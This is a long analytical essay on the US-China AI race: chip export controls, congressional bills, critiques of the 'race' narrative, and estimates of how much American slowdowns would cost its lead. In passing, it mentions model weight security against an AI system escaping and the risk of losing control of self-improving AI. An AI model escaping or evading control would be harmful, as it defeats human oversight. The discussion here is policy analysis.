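If the cost of a given AI capability falls by three quarters each year and China's computing power grows fourfold, China would need about 15 months to make up the 31-fold disadvantage and 6 months to make up the fourfold one. On these rough assumptions, a ban on the B30A preserves about nine months of the American lead.

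This is the best-case scenario for the controls, because it leaves out smuggling, rented chips and copying. America's large advantage in chips has so far given it a lead of only months in finished models, although that lead might have been even smaller without the controls.

### What safety advocates gained

Nine months would be valuable if American developers used the time to test their systems or work on controlling them, but the bills do not require this. The AI OVERWATCH Act would direct the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for beating China, so safety advocates who supported the bill were also supporting an official plan to win the race.

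The bill's limits on remote access also follow the hawks' reasoning, since such access would strengthen Chinese AI. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* had argued that Chinese companies should have monitored cloud access, which the bill restricts. Location checks are more useful for safety, since governments could also use them to enforce an agreement with China.

In domestic AI policy, the coalition's allies mostly helped to prevent a loss. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House that month, voted for the budget bill, and Foster, his Democratic partner on the act, voted against it. The bill was mainly about taxes and spending, so their votes are not good evidence of their views on AI.

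In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Banks, Cotton, Ricketts, Scott, Warren, Cortez Masto and Shaheen all voted to remove it, but so did Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban until it was clear it would lose. When supporters tried to revive the idea in that year's defence bill, 280 state lawmakers objected, including 176 Democrats and 103 Republicans, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Congress left both the proposal and the GAIN AI Act out of the final text.

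Defending the states' right to regulate AI does not itself impose a duty on developers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems for government testing before release. Neither was among the six senators who introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but those laws did not result from the chip bills.

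Warren supported both regulating AI and restricting chip sales to China. At the December hearing she said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in "unlimited development" of AI, but added that people could oppose arming China whatever they thought about regulation (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Because the two questions were separate, the coalition was broad, and Scott, who had just told the same hearing that losing the AI race was "not an option", could support every limit on China without accepting any on American developers.

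## The researchers who called the race with China a fiction

Senator Tim Scott wanted to restrict chip exports and Jensen Huang wanted to expand them, but both argued that America had to win a global contest over AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, had challenged that premise in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that China was not trying to reach AGI first, and that Americans who said it was might provoke it into trying. He and Stephen Cave had warned about describing AI development as a race in 2018, four years before Washington imposed broad chip controls, so he did not invent the argument to oppose the controls.

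### What he meant by a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he thought the supposed race between the United States and China had only one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He accepted that the two countries compete over AI, but objected to the stronger claim that both are rushing towards superintelligence and that the first to reach it will dominate the world.

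Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw how people with very different beliefs about AI could support the same policy. Some want their country to reach superintelligence first. Others consider superintelligence a fantasy but may back some of the same measures to stay ahead in an ordinary technology that matters for national power. He thought this difference in beliefs was dangerous, and asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed wildly about what the bomb could do. Dan Hendrycks's plan for deterrence through sabotage has this problem, because it works only if both governments take superintelligence seriously.

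Other writers have questioned whether there is anything to win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) called the race "more a convenient fiction" because new methods spread so fast that a lead means little. A specialist in Chinese technology, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubted that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Both arguments would still apply if Beijing started a crash programme.

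Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing to AGI, that talk of a race could start one, and that such talk prevents cooperation. Each claim needs a separate test, because talk of a race could damage cooperation even if the race is real.

### Who told the story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yiling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the story to win policies it wanted. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, cites advertisements, congressional testimony, companies' submissions to the government and interviews with China specialists. Such evidence can show that a claim was useful to the people who made it, but not that they disbelieved it. Liu accepts that some of them were sincere.

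The article divides the history into roughly three periods:

| Period | Who promoted the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Technology and defence companies | Less regulation, public money and military contracts |
| 2021–2024 | Eric Schmidt's commission, Biden officials, AI companies and some think tanks | Chip controls, and more spending on research and military AI |
| 2025 | Trump's advisers, AI companies and investors | Less regulation, faster construction of data centres and wide use of American technology |

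The story began in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had used the claim as a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

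Companies later used the same argument against AI safety rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. A website funded by Marc Andreessen's investment firm told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language in Anthropic's submission. Google used milder language, writing that policy would decide a "global AI competition".

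The premise of a race with China does little to settle whether selling chips or withholding them is wiser, because it can justify both. Biden's officials used it to justify withholding chips, because many of them feared that China might reach AGI first. Trump's advisers were divided on whether AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent a harmful distraction. David Sacks used the race to argue for selling more chips.

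Liu blames technology companies most, but says organisations with AI safety funding played a smaller part. The article names CSET and RAND among those that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and notes that Open Philanthropy funded both. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The article discloses that the foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits. The foundation also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu and Hashim, two of the paper's four authors, therefore had some reason to go easy on the foundation, although the article does name it.

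The emphasis on companies fits the campaigns against regulation better than it fits the chip controls. Nvidia fought the controls, and several of the officials behind the 2022 rule had come from CSET. Schmidt's commission, which Liu describes as full of industry insiders, is a better example of business influence. But it recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, not the later ban on commercial chip sales.

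Other critics had also complained about commercial motives before these researchers did. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed academic and policy writing on the subject and found critics who thought the narrative exaggerated China's abilities and served technology firms and defence contractors. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim about China, but only evidence about China can refute the claim.

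### What Beijing says it wants

The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is China's most comprehensive plan for AI. By Liu's account, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting industries to use AI, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less dramatic than the English one.

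In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw today's methods as a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. The government was helping both large and small companies get computing power, whereas a crash programme would gather it in one place. Liu likewise found no concerted effort to build up the centralised compute that a state AGI project would need.

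This is the best evidence for the thesis, because a government can leave its ambitions out of a public plan more easily than it can hide a huge data centre. Later reports also support the thesis. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) described officials intent on spreading AI through the economy in forms they could monitor and steer. But Beijing does want to be ahead. In November 2026, its main planning agency announced that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of AI use, according to the Japanese-language People's Daily report *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026).

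The investment figures are less persuasive. Liu notes that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a poor proxy for Alibaba or ByteDance, which can pay for AI out of their other businesses. The comparison also leaves out state finance. Amadori and colleagues cite a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) programme for AI and robotics, which they attribute to the government. The state-owned Bank of China announced it. Funding for a whole industry is more consistent with a policy of spreading AI than with a race to AGI, but it shows that Chinese spending is larger than Zhipu's fundraising suggests.

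Low spending could also be a result of the chip controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, told Liu that China's strategy suited its strengths in industry, data and mid-level talent. She thought Chinese laboratories, with fewer advanced chips and less money, would be unwise to rely entirely on ever larger models. If they are holding back because they lack chips, a supporter of the controls could reply that the policy is working and that China might race once it had enough. It is impossible to tell from the spending figures what Beijing would choose if it had as much compute as the United States.

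### Chinese companies and AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Some Chinese scientists expect to reach it by a different method. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is also trying to build AGI, but he doubts that larger language models will be enough and argues that a true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world.

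Chinese models had also become much stronger, and by late 2026 the best were only months behind the best American ones. Chen and Gu (2026) reported in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that Kimi K3 was the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). A larger model is not necessarily more capable.

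Whether this counts as racing depends on whether the term refers to governments or companies. The title of the Wire China article compares a country with another country's companies. If racing means a government project to reach AGI, neither China nor the United States appears to be racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and that neither country has the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes. If racing means that leading companies are trying to build AGI, companies in both countries are doing so, although the American ones have far more chips and money.

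Garrison Lovely, a journalist who had criticised the Economic and Security Review Commission's call for an AGI programme, said he would accept that a government was racing if it took dramatic action, such as moving a large share of the country's compute into projects it owned or had contracted. His example came from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which one group of Chinese developers uses almost half of the country's AI compute and more than 80% of new chips go to a single site. Nothing like that had happened by the time of Liu's article.

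Lovely's test would settle the argument if China met it, but it would give little warning, because a country could have several AGI companies close to the frontier before its government took them over. Strong private laboratories might be enough to justify an American official's concern about falling behind. Jacob Helberg's claim that "China is racing towards AGI" went further, and the evidence does not support it. It is reasonable to conclude that Chinese companies are competing to build AGI while their government has other priorities.

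### Could talk of a race start one?

Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel forced to race if the American story of a race takes hold. China has changed its AI policy suddenly before. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the victory of Google DeepMind's program over the world's best Go players a "Sputnik moment" for China. According to the paper, which draws on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Xi Jinping reacted by declaring that China had to lead in AI. China's national AI plan followed soon after, in 2017. However, Xi was responding to what an American-owned company had done, not to anything Americans had said about China.

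American actions have also changed what Chinese companies do. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how developers adapted by making models that needed less computing power. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying China chips speeds up its search for substitutes. The research firm Rhodium Group sees a "snowball effect", in which each American restriction leads to a Chinese response and then harsher restrictions. It fears that Beijing could look for leverage over Taiwan.

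The effect of American rhetoric alone is harder to find. Americans had been talking about a race for eight years when the AI Action Plan announced one in its first line in July 2025. A month later Beijing published the AI+ Initiative, which didn't mention AGI. Officials had probably written most of it before the Action Plan came out, so the timing proves little. The Five-Year Plan's cautious phrase could also be an early sign of change. Lovely thought DeepSeek's success had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI, which again suggests that Beijing pays more attention to results than to speeches.

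So the prophecy has not fulfilled itself yet. Talk of a race could still do harm indirectly, by persuading Washington to adopt measures that Beijing answers in kind. If so, chip controls are more worrying than newspaper advertisements, and *The Most Dangerous Fiction* becomes an argument against controls that many safety advocates support.

### Does talk of a race prevent cooperation?

China has several organisations that foreign safety researchers could work with. In February 2025 leading Chinese scientists and policy specialists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It published a framework for international cooperation against serious AI risks. In 2024 a Communist Party reform programme called for a system to oversee AI safety, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global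 AI governance. These are statements of intent, and by Anthropic's count most leading Chinese laboratories still published no safety test results in 2025.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the Washington think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's talk of a race made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. Americans who favour cooperation can also come under attack. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for joint regulation, critics accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials".

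Some of the obstacles are official decisions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The Commerce Department also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist, despite the academy's earlier call for cooperation. A safety researcher who wants to work with the academy now faces a legal obstacle as well as a political one, and softer language in Washington would not remove the legal obstacle.

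Yet talk of a race has not made agreement impossible. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but in September 2026 he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on what both now called "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States and the Soviet Union likewise negotiated limits on nuclear weapons during a real arms race. A dialogue is much easier to agree on than inspections or limits, which race talk may still obstruct. The evidence supports the narrower claim that such talk weakens the people in both countries who want safeguards.

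### The opposite mistake

People who opposed a race also misjudged China. In 2025 a LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, collected predictions by AI safety advocates and asked why nobody had reconsidered them. Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner against superintelligence, had said in an interview that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. Another user, Eva_B, had written that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States to develop AGI. The post argued that many people had based their support for a pause on such beliefs, and singled out the idea that the Communist Party was afraid of AI.

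Leahy replied that his statement had been accurate when he made it, about two years earlier. He argued that only American companies had been promoting the race then, and that others had since joined it, as he had feared. He compared his critic to someone who mocks a person for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. This explains why he changed his mind, but a risk forecast should cover the next few years, and anyone who had relied on his would have been badly prepared for DeepSeek.

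Lovely's answer was more careful. He pointed out that he had never ruled out a Chinese race and had only asked Helberg for evidence. But he conceded that DeepSeek had weakened a comment he had once publicised, in which the writer Gwern Branwen argued that China had no interest in an AI arms race because it expected to catch up later at its leisure. The post's author had asked for this kind of response to evidence but was not satisfied with Lovely's.

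One participant suspected that opponents of the race had been slow to mention Chinese progress because the news might speed up the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh accuses hawks of exaggerating the Chinese threat because it suits them, and if the suspicion is right, opponents of the race played it down for the same reason. Safety advocates who want a pause also have a motive to believe that Beijing would welcome one.

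The participants disagreed about what the failed predictions implied. One accepted that people had underestimated Chinese AI and had not expected it to be so open, but said the claim that China would refuse to pause was only the author's theory. Another argued that the original premises still held because China was short of compute and its leaders valued stability. The author replied that China was plainly not pausing.

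That answer refutes the most hopeful version of the argument, Max Tegmark's expectation that each government would stop its own companies from building uncontrollable AGI even without a treaty. By late 2026 neither had, and Beijing had instead encouraged its companies to develop better models and give them away. But the fact that a government continues while its rival does the same does not show that it would reject an agreement for both to stop, and at the time of the LessWrong debate Washington had never offered one.

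## Would an American slowdown hand the lead to China?

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that it would let China get ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in May 2023 that one "peril" was slowing American industry so much that China or somebody else moved faster. Katja Grace in 2022, Helen Toner and two co-authors in 2023, and Scott Alexander in 2025 argued that such fears were mistaken or exaggerated. They make a good case for the modest safety rules that American legislatures have considered. A long pause is riskier, because in 2026 the United States was only about seven months ahead.

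### Alexander's warning in 2022

Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with AI safety advocates. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published in August 2022, he asked why these advocates did not oppose AI companies the way environmentalists oppose oil companies. He wrote that two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing the most to advance AI (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022).

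His main objection was that American rules would not bind Chinese companies, and that Beijing considered leadership in AI essential to its national security. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

The dates were only an illustration, but they put China eight years behind OpenAI. A country that far ahead could regulate a good deal and still keep its lead. But Alexander was thinking of rules that would cripple the industry, like Europe's ban on genetically modified organisms and America's restrictions on nuclear power.

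### Grace on whether to race

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, replied that December. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compared three games in which two players decide whether to build a dangerous technology. Building costs 1 point. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. In a "suicide race", a term Grace used almost two years before Tegmark, everyone loses 10 points if anyone builds. The third game has a 50% chance of each result. One player's expected scores are:

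| | Arms race | 50% chance of destruction | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse choice in the suicide race. When the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

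Under her scores, the chance of destruction, *p*, determines which game the two sides are playing. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is better than holding back together only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival is building anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 for holding back until *p* reaches 90%. Grace made up the scores, and she pointed out that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. Still, they show how people who agree about China can disagree about racing if their estimates of *p* differ. In October 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, which makes racing the better choice in this example.

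Grace also modelled a rival that does no safety work. A player who also does none wins half the time, while one who works only on safety never wins. She found that the player should still choose safety, because the rival can use half of that work, and making the rival's AI safer is worth more than an even chance of winning. This result assumes that the rival uses the research and would rarely misuse a safe AI, and a China hawk would reject the second assumption.

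As evidence, she notes that countries have often held back valuable technologies without a treaty. Human cloning is rare everywhere, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. These cases show that Beijing sometimes restrains its researchers for its own reasons, but neither technology promised a military advantage like the one many officials expect from AI.

Grace also objected to advice that considered only what America could do. If only fear of China kept Washington from slowing down, she argued, China could propose that both countries slow down, and Washington would agree. She thought people worried about AI should try to persuade the Chinese as well. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had answered.

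### Regulating from a position of strength

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) answered Altman's warning a month later in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article. Toner, of CSET, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The three argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research and technology. Chinese developers also faced much stricter rules than their American competitors. Toner, Xiao and Ding doubted that regulation would slow American innovation, and concluded that even if it did, China was not about to surge ahead.

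By late 2026 American companies still had the best models, as they had expected, but several Chinese companies were close behind. The Chinese companies' dependence on American technology helps explain both facts, because a company that learns from its rivals can follow them closely without being able to pass them.

### Alexander's case in 2025

Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, divided the competition into three levels:

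- **Compute.** The United States had about ten times as much as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years.
- **Models.** Their quality depends mainly on the compute used to train them, so the United States led here too.
- **Applications.** China had the best chance of winning here, because it is better at most advanced manufacturing and its government can override objections to new technology.

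He thought China had accepted this position and adopted a "fast follow" strategy. It expected to need ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it would smuggle chips and copy American methods to stay within a year or two, while putting its weaker AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than America did.

Alexander then estimated the cost of the safety laws under discussion, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They called for the largest developers to write safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and test models for abilities such as hacking infrastructure. He guessed that testing would cost a company $25 million, which is 0.1% of $25 billion, his minimum estimate for training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for later requirements, such as outside audits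 and location checks on chips.

If a safety rule raises the cost of training by 2%, a tenfold American advantage in compute shrinks to about 9.8 (10 ÷ 1.02). Alexander admitted that he might be wrong by a factor of ten. A rule that added 10% would leave the advantage at about 9.1, and ten such rules, each adding 10% of the original cost, would cut it to 5. David Sacks opposed safety regulation because of the race with China, but Alexander warned that the chip sales Sacks favoured could reduce the American advantage in new compute from about thirtyfold to less than twofold.

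Alexander was more worried about laws that affect applications. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year for discrimination if they used AI to make decisions. He thought such requirements could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI at all, whereas a safety test is a minor expense for a company worth a trillion dollars.

He also argued that it was too early to know even the sign of the effect, meaning whether safety rules would shorten the American lead or lengthen it. He gave four ways in which they might lengthen it:

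- SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights. Good security keeps out Chinese spies as well as stopping an AI system from escaping.
- Location checks would help to monitor a future pause, but would also make chips harder to smuggle.
- American precautions could strengthen people in China who want precautions there and hear the same warnings about falling behind.
- Modest rules now might prevent an accident that would lead a frightened government to impose much harsher ones, as governments did with aviation after 9/11.

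Location checks are the most convincing example, because hawks in Congress later supported them to stop smuggling. Securing model weights does little against distillation, the kind of copying Anthropic complained about. The other two depend on political reactions that are hard to predict.

### How his argument changed

Alexander's two conclusions are compatible, because rules that cripple American companies could give China the lead even if rules that cost them 2% would not. The evidence had also changed. Washington imposed its first broad chip controls two months after his 2022 post, and lawmakers later proposed lighter rules than he had feared.

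Alexander's views on who should win are harder to reconcile. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), he pointed out that nobody rules the world because they won a race for electricity or cars. Being first would be decisive only if AI improved itself extremely fast, in which case he thought people would almost certainly lose control of it. If they kept control, he thought Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg were all decent enough to let everyone share in the abundance. He did not think the choice between their systems was worth any reduction in humanity's chance of survival.

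In 2025 he wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China" because they understood superintelligence well enough not to want dictators to have it. He mentioned an article crediting effective altruists in Washington with some of the strongest bills to preserve American supremacy in AI.

Alexander had said he was accepting the idea of a race for the purposes of the essay, much as Zvi Mowshowitz borrowed the government's premises to defend chip controls. But he presented the wish to win as one that safety advocates really held, even though his calculation did not require it. This could be belief drift, or it could be a return to an older view, since he had already implied in his question about 2040 and 2048 that a Chinese victory would be worse.

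### Krishnan's reply

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan accepted most of Alexander's points but not the conclusion. He argued that the price of tests was a poor measure of the burden of regulation. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thought it slowed the business by much more than that. He also argued that new rules make people wait for approval, may put off young researchers, and tend to multiply.

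Alexander and Krishnan were talking about different things. Alexander calculated a cost that a company pays for each model, which makes every model slightly smaller. He counted a tenfold difference in compute as one to two years of progress, so a 2% cost amounts to a delay of three to six days. Krishnan was describing a slower pace of work, which causes a loss that grows every month. Neither had evidence of how much the proposed laws would slow anyone down.

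Krishnan also doubted that China would remain content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and the Communist Party can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity. Krishnan thought chip restrictions were probably good, even though they help Huawei.

He concluded that the answer depended on how AI would develop. If AI soon began improving itself rapidly and China was close behind, even a small delay could be disastrous. If progress was gradual, losing the lead might leave America in Europe's position, which he considered bad but tolerable. The harm from regulation would then depend mainly on whether it slowed the use of AI.

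One reader, who knew many AI researchers, objected that most wanted to build AGI with some care, so safety rules were unlikely to drive them away. Another argued that even self-improving AI might not guarantee victory, because a rival could start a few months later and improve faster. Alexander's 2023 post suggests a further objection, that people are most likely to lose control of AI when it is rapidly improving itself, so that is a bad time to save a few weeks by skipping tests.

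Readers of Alexander's essay objected that he had left out the more burdensome proposals. Some safety advocates want to limit each training run to the compute used for the last generation of models, which would hold companies back more each year as they bought more chips. One reader argued that a country can sensibly adopt light rules alone, but that heavy ones, such as an order to stop advancing the frontier, make little sense without an international agreement. Alexander's estimate of 1–2% covers only the light rules.

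### The American lead in late 2026

More recent estimates put the American advantage in compute somewhat below tenfold. According to an early 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, American companies controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. By Alexander's conversion, a sevenfold advantage amounts to a lead of 10 to 20 months. But companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so the American advantage in training compute could be larger or smaller.

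Direct comparisons of models give a shorter lead. Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is another rough measure of the gap between the countries. Mozilla reached the same figure in a report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

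Other tests show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private tests. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private results may be more reliable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that Chinese models were about eight months behind and falling further back. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noted that only the American government could run some of CAISI's tests, and suspected that Chinese testers might reach the opposite conclusion.

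| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open models and leading American ones | 4 months |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models in May 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8–10 months |

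The gap in months also depends on how researchers count it. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index. It also found that the best models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explained that models come out at irregular intervals and seldom have equal scores. A researcher can count from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, from the nearest one below, or from a smooth line through all of them, and each method gives a different answer.

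Scores alone can make the countries look closer still. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. That figure does not show how long China would take to close it.

The gap also differs between skills. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some analysts thought it could reduce the American lead to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). A week later, British and American officials published preliminary results on its hacking ability (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). At the end of July, Chris McGuire mentioned that assessment but still thought Kimi K3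 was probably the most capable Chinese model (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*).

### What a slowdown would cost

If China keeps its present pace, every month of progress that America gives up shortens its lead by a month. Rules that slow American companies by 10% for two years cost 2.4 months and reduce a seven-month lead to 4.6. A full stop of one year costs 12 months and puts China five months ahead. The table repeats the calculation for a lead of four months and for one of 18, the middle of Alexander's range. A minus sign means that China is ahead:

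| American slowdown | Months lost | Lead left from 4 months | Lead left from 7 months | Lead left from 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for two years | 0.24 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| 10% for two years | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 15.6 |
| Full stop for six months | 6 | −2 | 1 | 12 |
| Full stop for one year | 12 | −8 | −5 | 6 |

Alexander's defence of light regulation therefore still works if the lead is much shorter than he thought, but a long stop is safe only if he was right about the lead's length. Dario Amodei's plan to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety also depends on a long lead, because spending six months of a seven-month lead would leave only one month.

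America can stop for longer and keep its lead if China slows down enough. If America leads by *L* months and stops for *T* months, it stays ahead only if China loses more than *T* − *L* months of progress. For a seven-month lead, that means slowing China by at least 42% during a one-year stop, 71% during a two-year stop and 88% during a five-year stop. A very long stop preserves the lead only if China almost stops as well.

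Chip controls might slow China without its consent. But China's current pace already reflects the controls of 2022 and 2023, so only tighter controls or better enforcement would count towards these percentages.

An American slowdown might also slow China if Chinese companies depend on copying American models. Suppose that 60% of China's progress comes from copying new American models and 40% from its own work. If copying ended as soon as new American models stopped appearing, China would advance only 4.8 months during a one-year American stop, and a seven-month American lead would shrink to 2.2 months. However, Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on sale. They might catch up by copying, but they would need their own research to pull ahead.

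DeepSeek's V3 suggests how quickly Chinese labs could catch up. In December 2024 it reached 94.1 on a combined score calculated by SemiAnalysis, almost matching the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. Krishnan doubted that stolen secrets explained much of China's progress. If he was right, China's reliance on copying would do less to protect the American lead during a long halt.

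If American companies fell behind during a stop, they might be able to catch up afterwards by continuing to buy chips during the stop and then using their larger supply. This would do little to reassure someone who expects a few months' lead in superintelligence to be decisive.

### If both countries paused

Most supporters of a long pause want China to pause too. Alexander quoted the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China would sign and governments could enforce. If both countries stopped, the gap between their models would stay the same. In March 2026 Alexander wrote a satirical dialogue about opponents who keep insisting that a pause has to be unilateral. He later wrote in *Open Thread 427* that there were good objections to a pause, but that they were mostly missing from the public debate.

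Some of Alexander's readers raised one of those objections, that China could keep building chip factories if a treaty stopped only the training of new models. If America started with seven times as much compute as China and increased it by 50% a year, while China doubled its own each year, the American advantage would be only 1.7 to 1 after five years. Neither country would have trained a better model, but America would have lost most of the advantage that Alexander's argument relied on. Another reader replied that China had more reason to accept a pause while it was behind, so waiting could make an agreement harder to get.

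Others asked what supporters of a pause would do if China refused to join, and suspected that many would want the United States to stop anyway. With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop alone for six months while it sought an agreement and still be slightly ahead if the talks failed. With only a four-month lead, it would have to resume after three months to stay ahead.

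## The call to slow down in September 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who had campaigned for tighter chip controls since January 2025, asked the AI industry to slow down. At the start of the year he had thought this impossible, because autocracies would keep building AI if democracies held back. He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He also asked Washington to keep American chips and chipmaking machines out of China, so the essay included parts of both the safety advocates' and the hawks' programmes.

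### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Announcing his resignation on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). The post had 172 million views by X's count.

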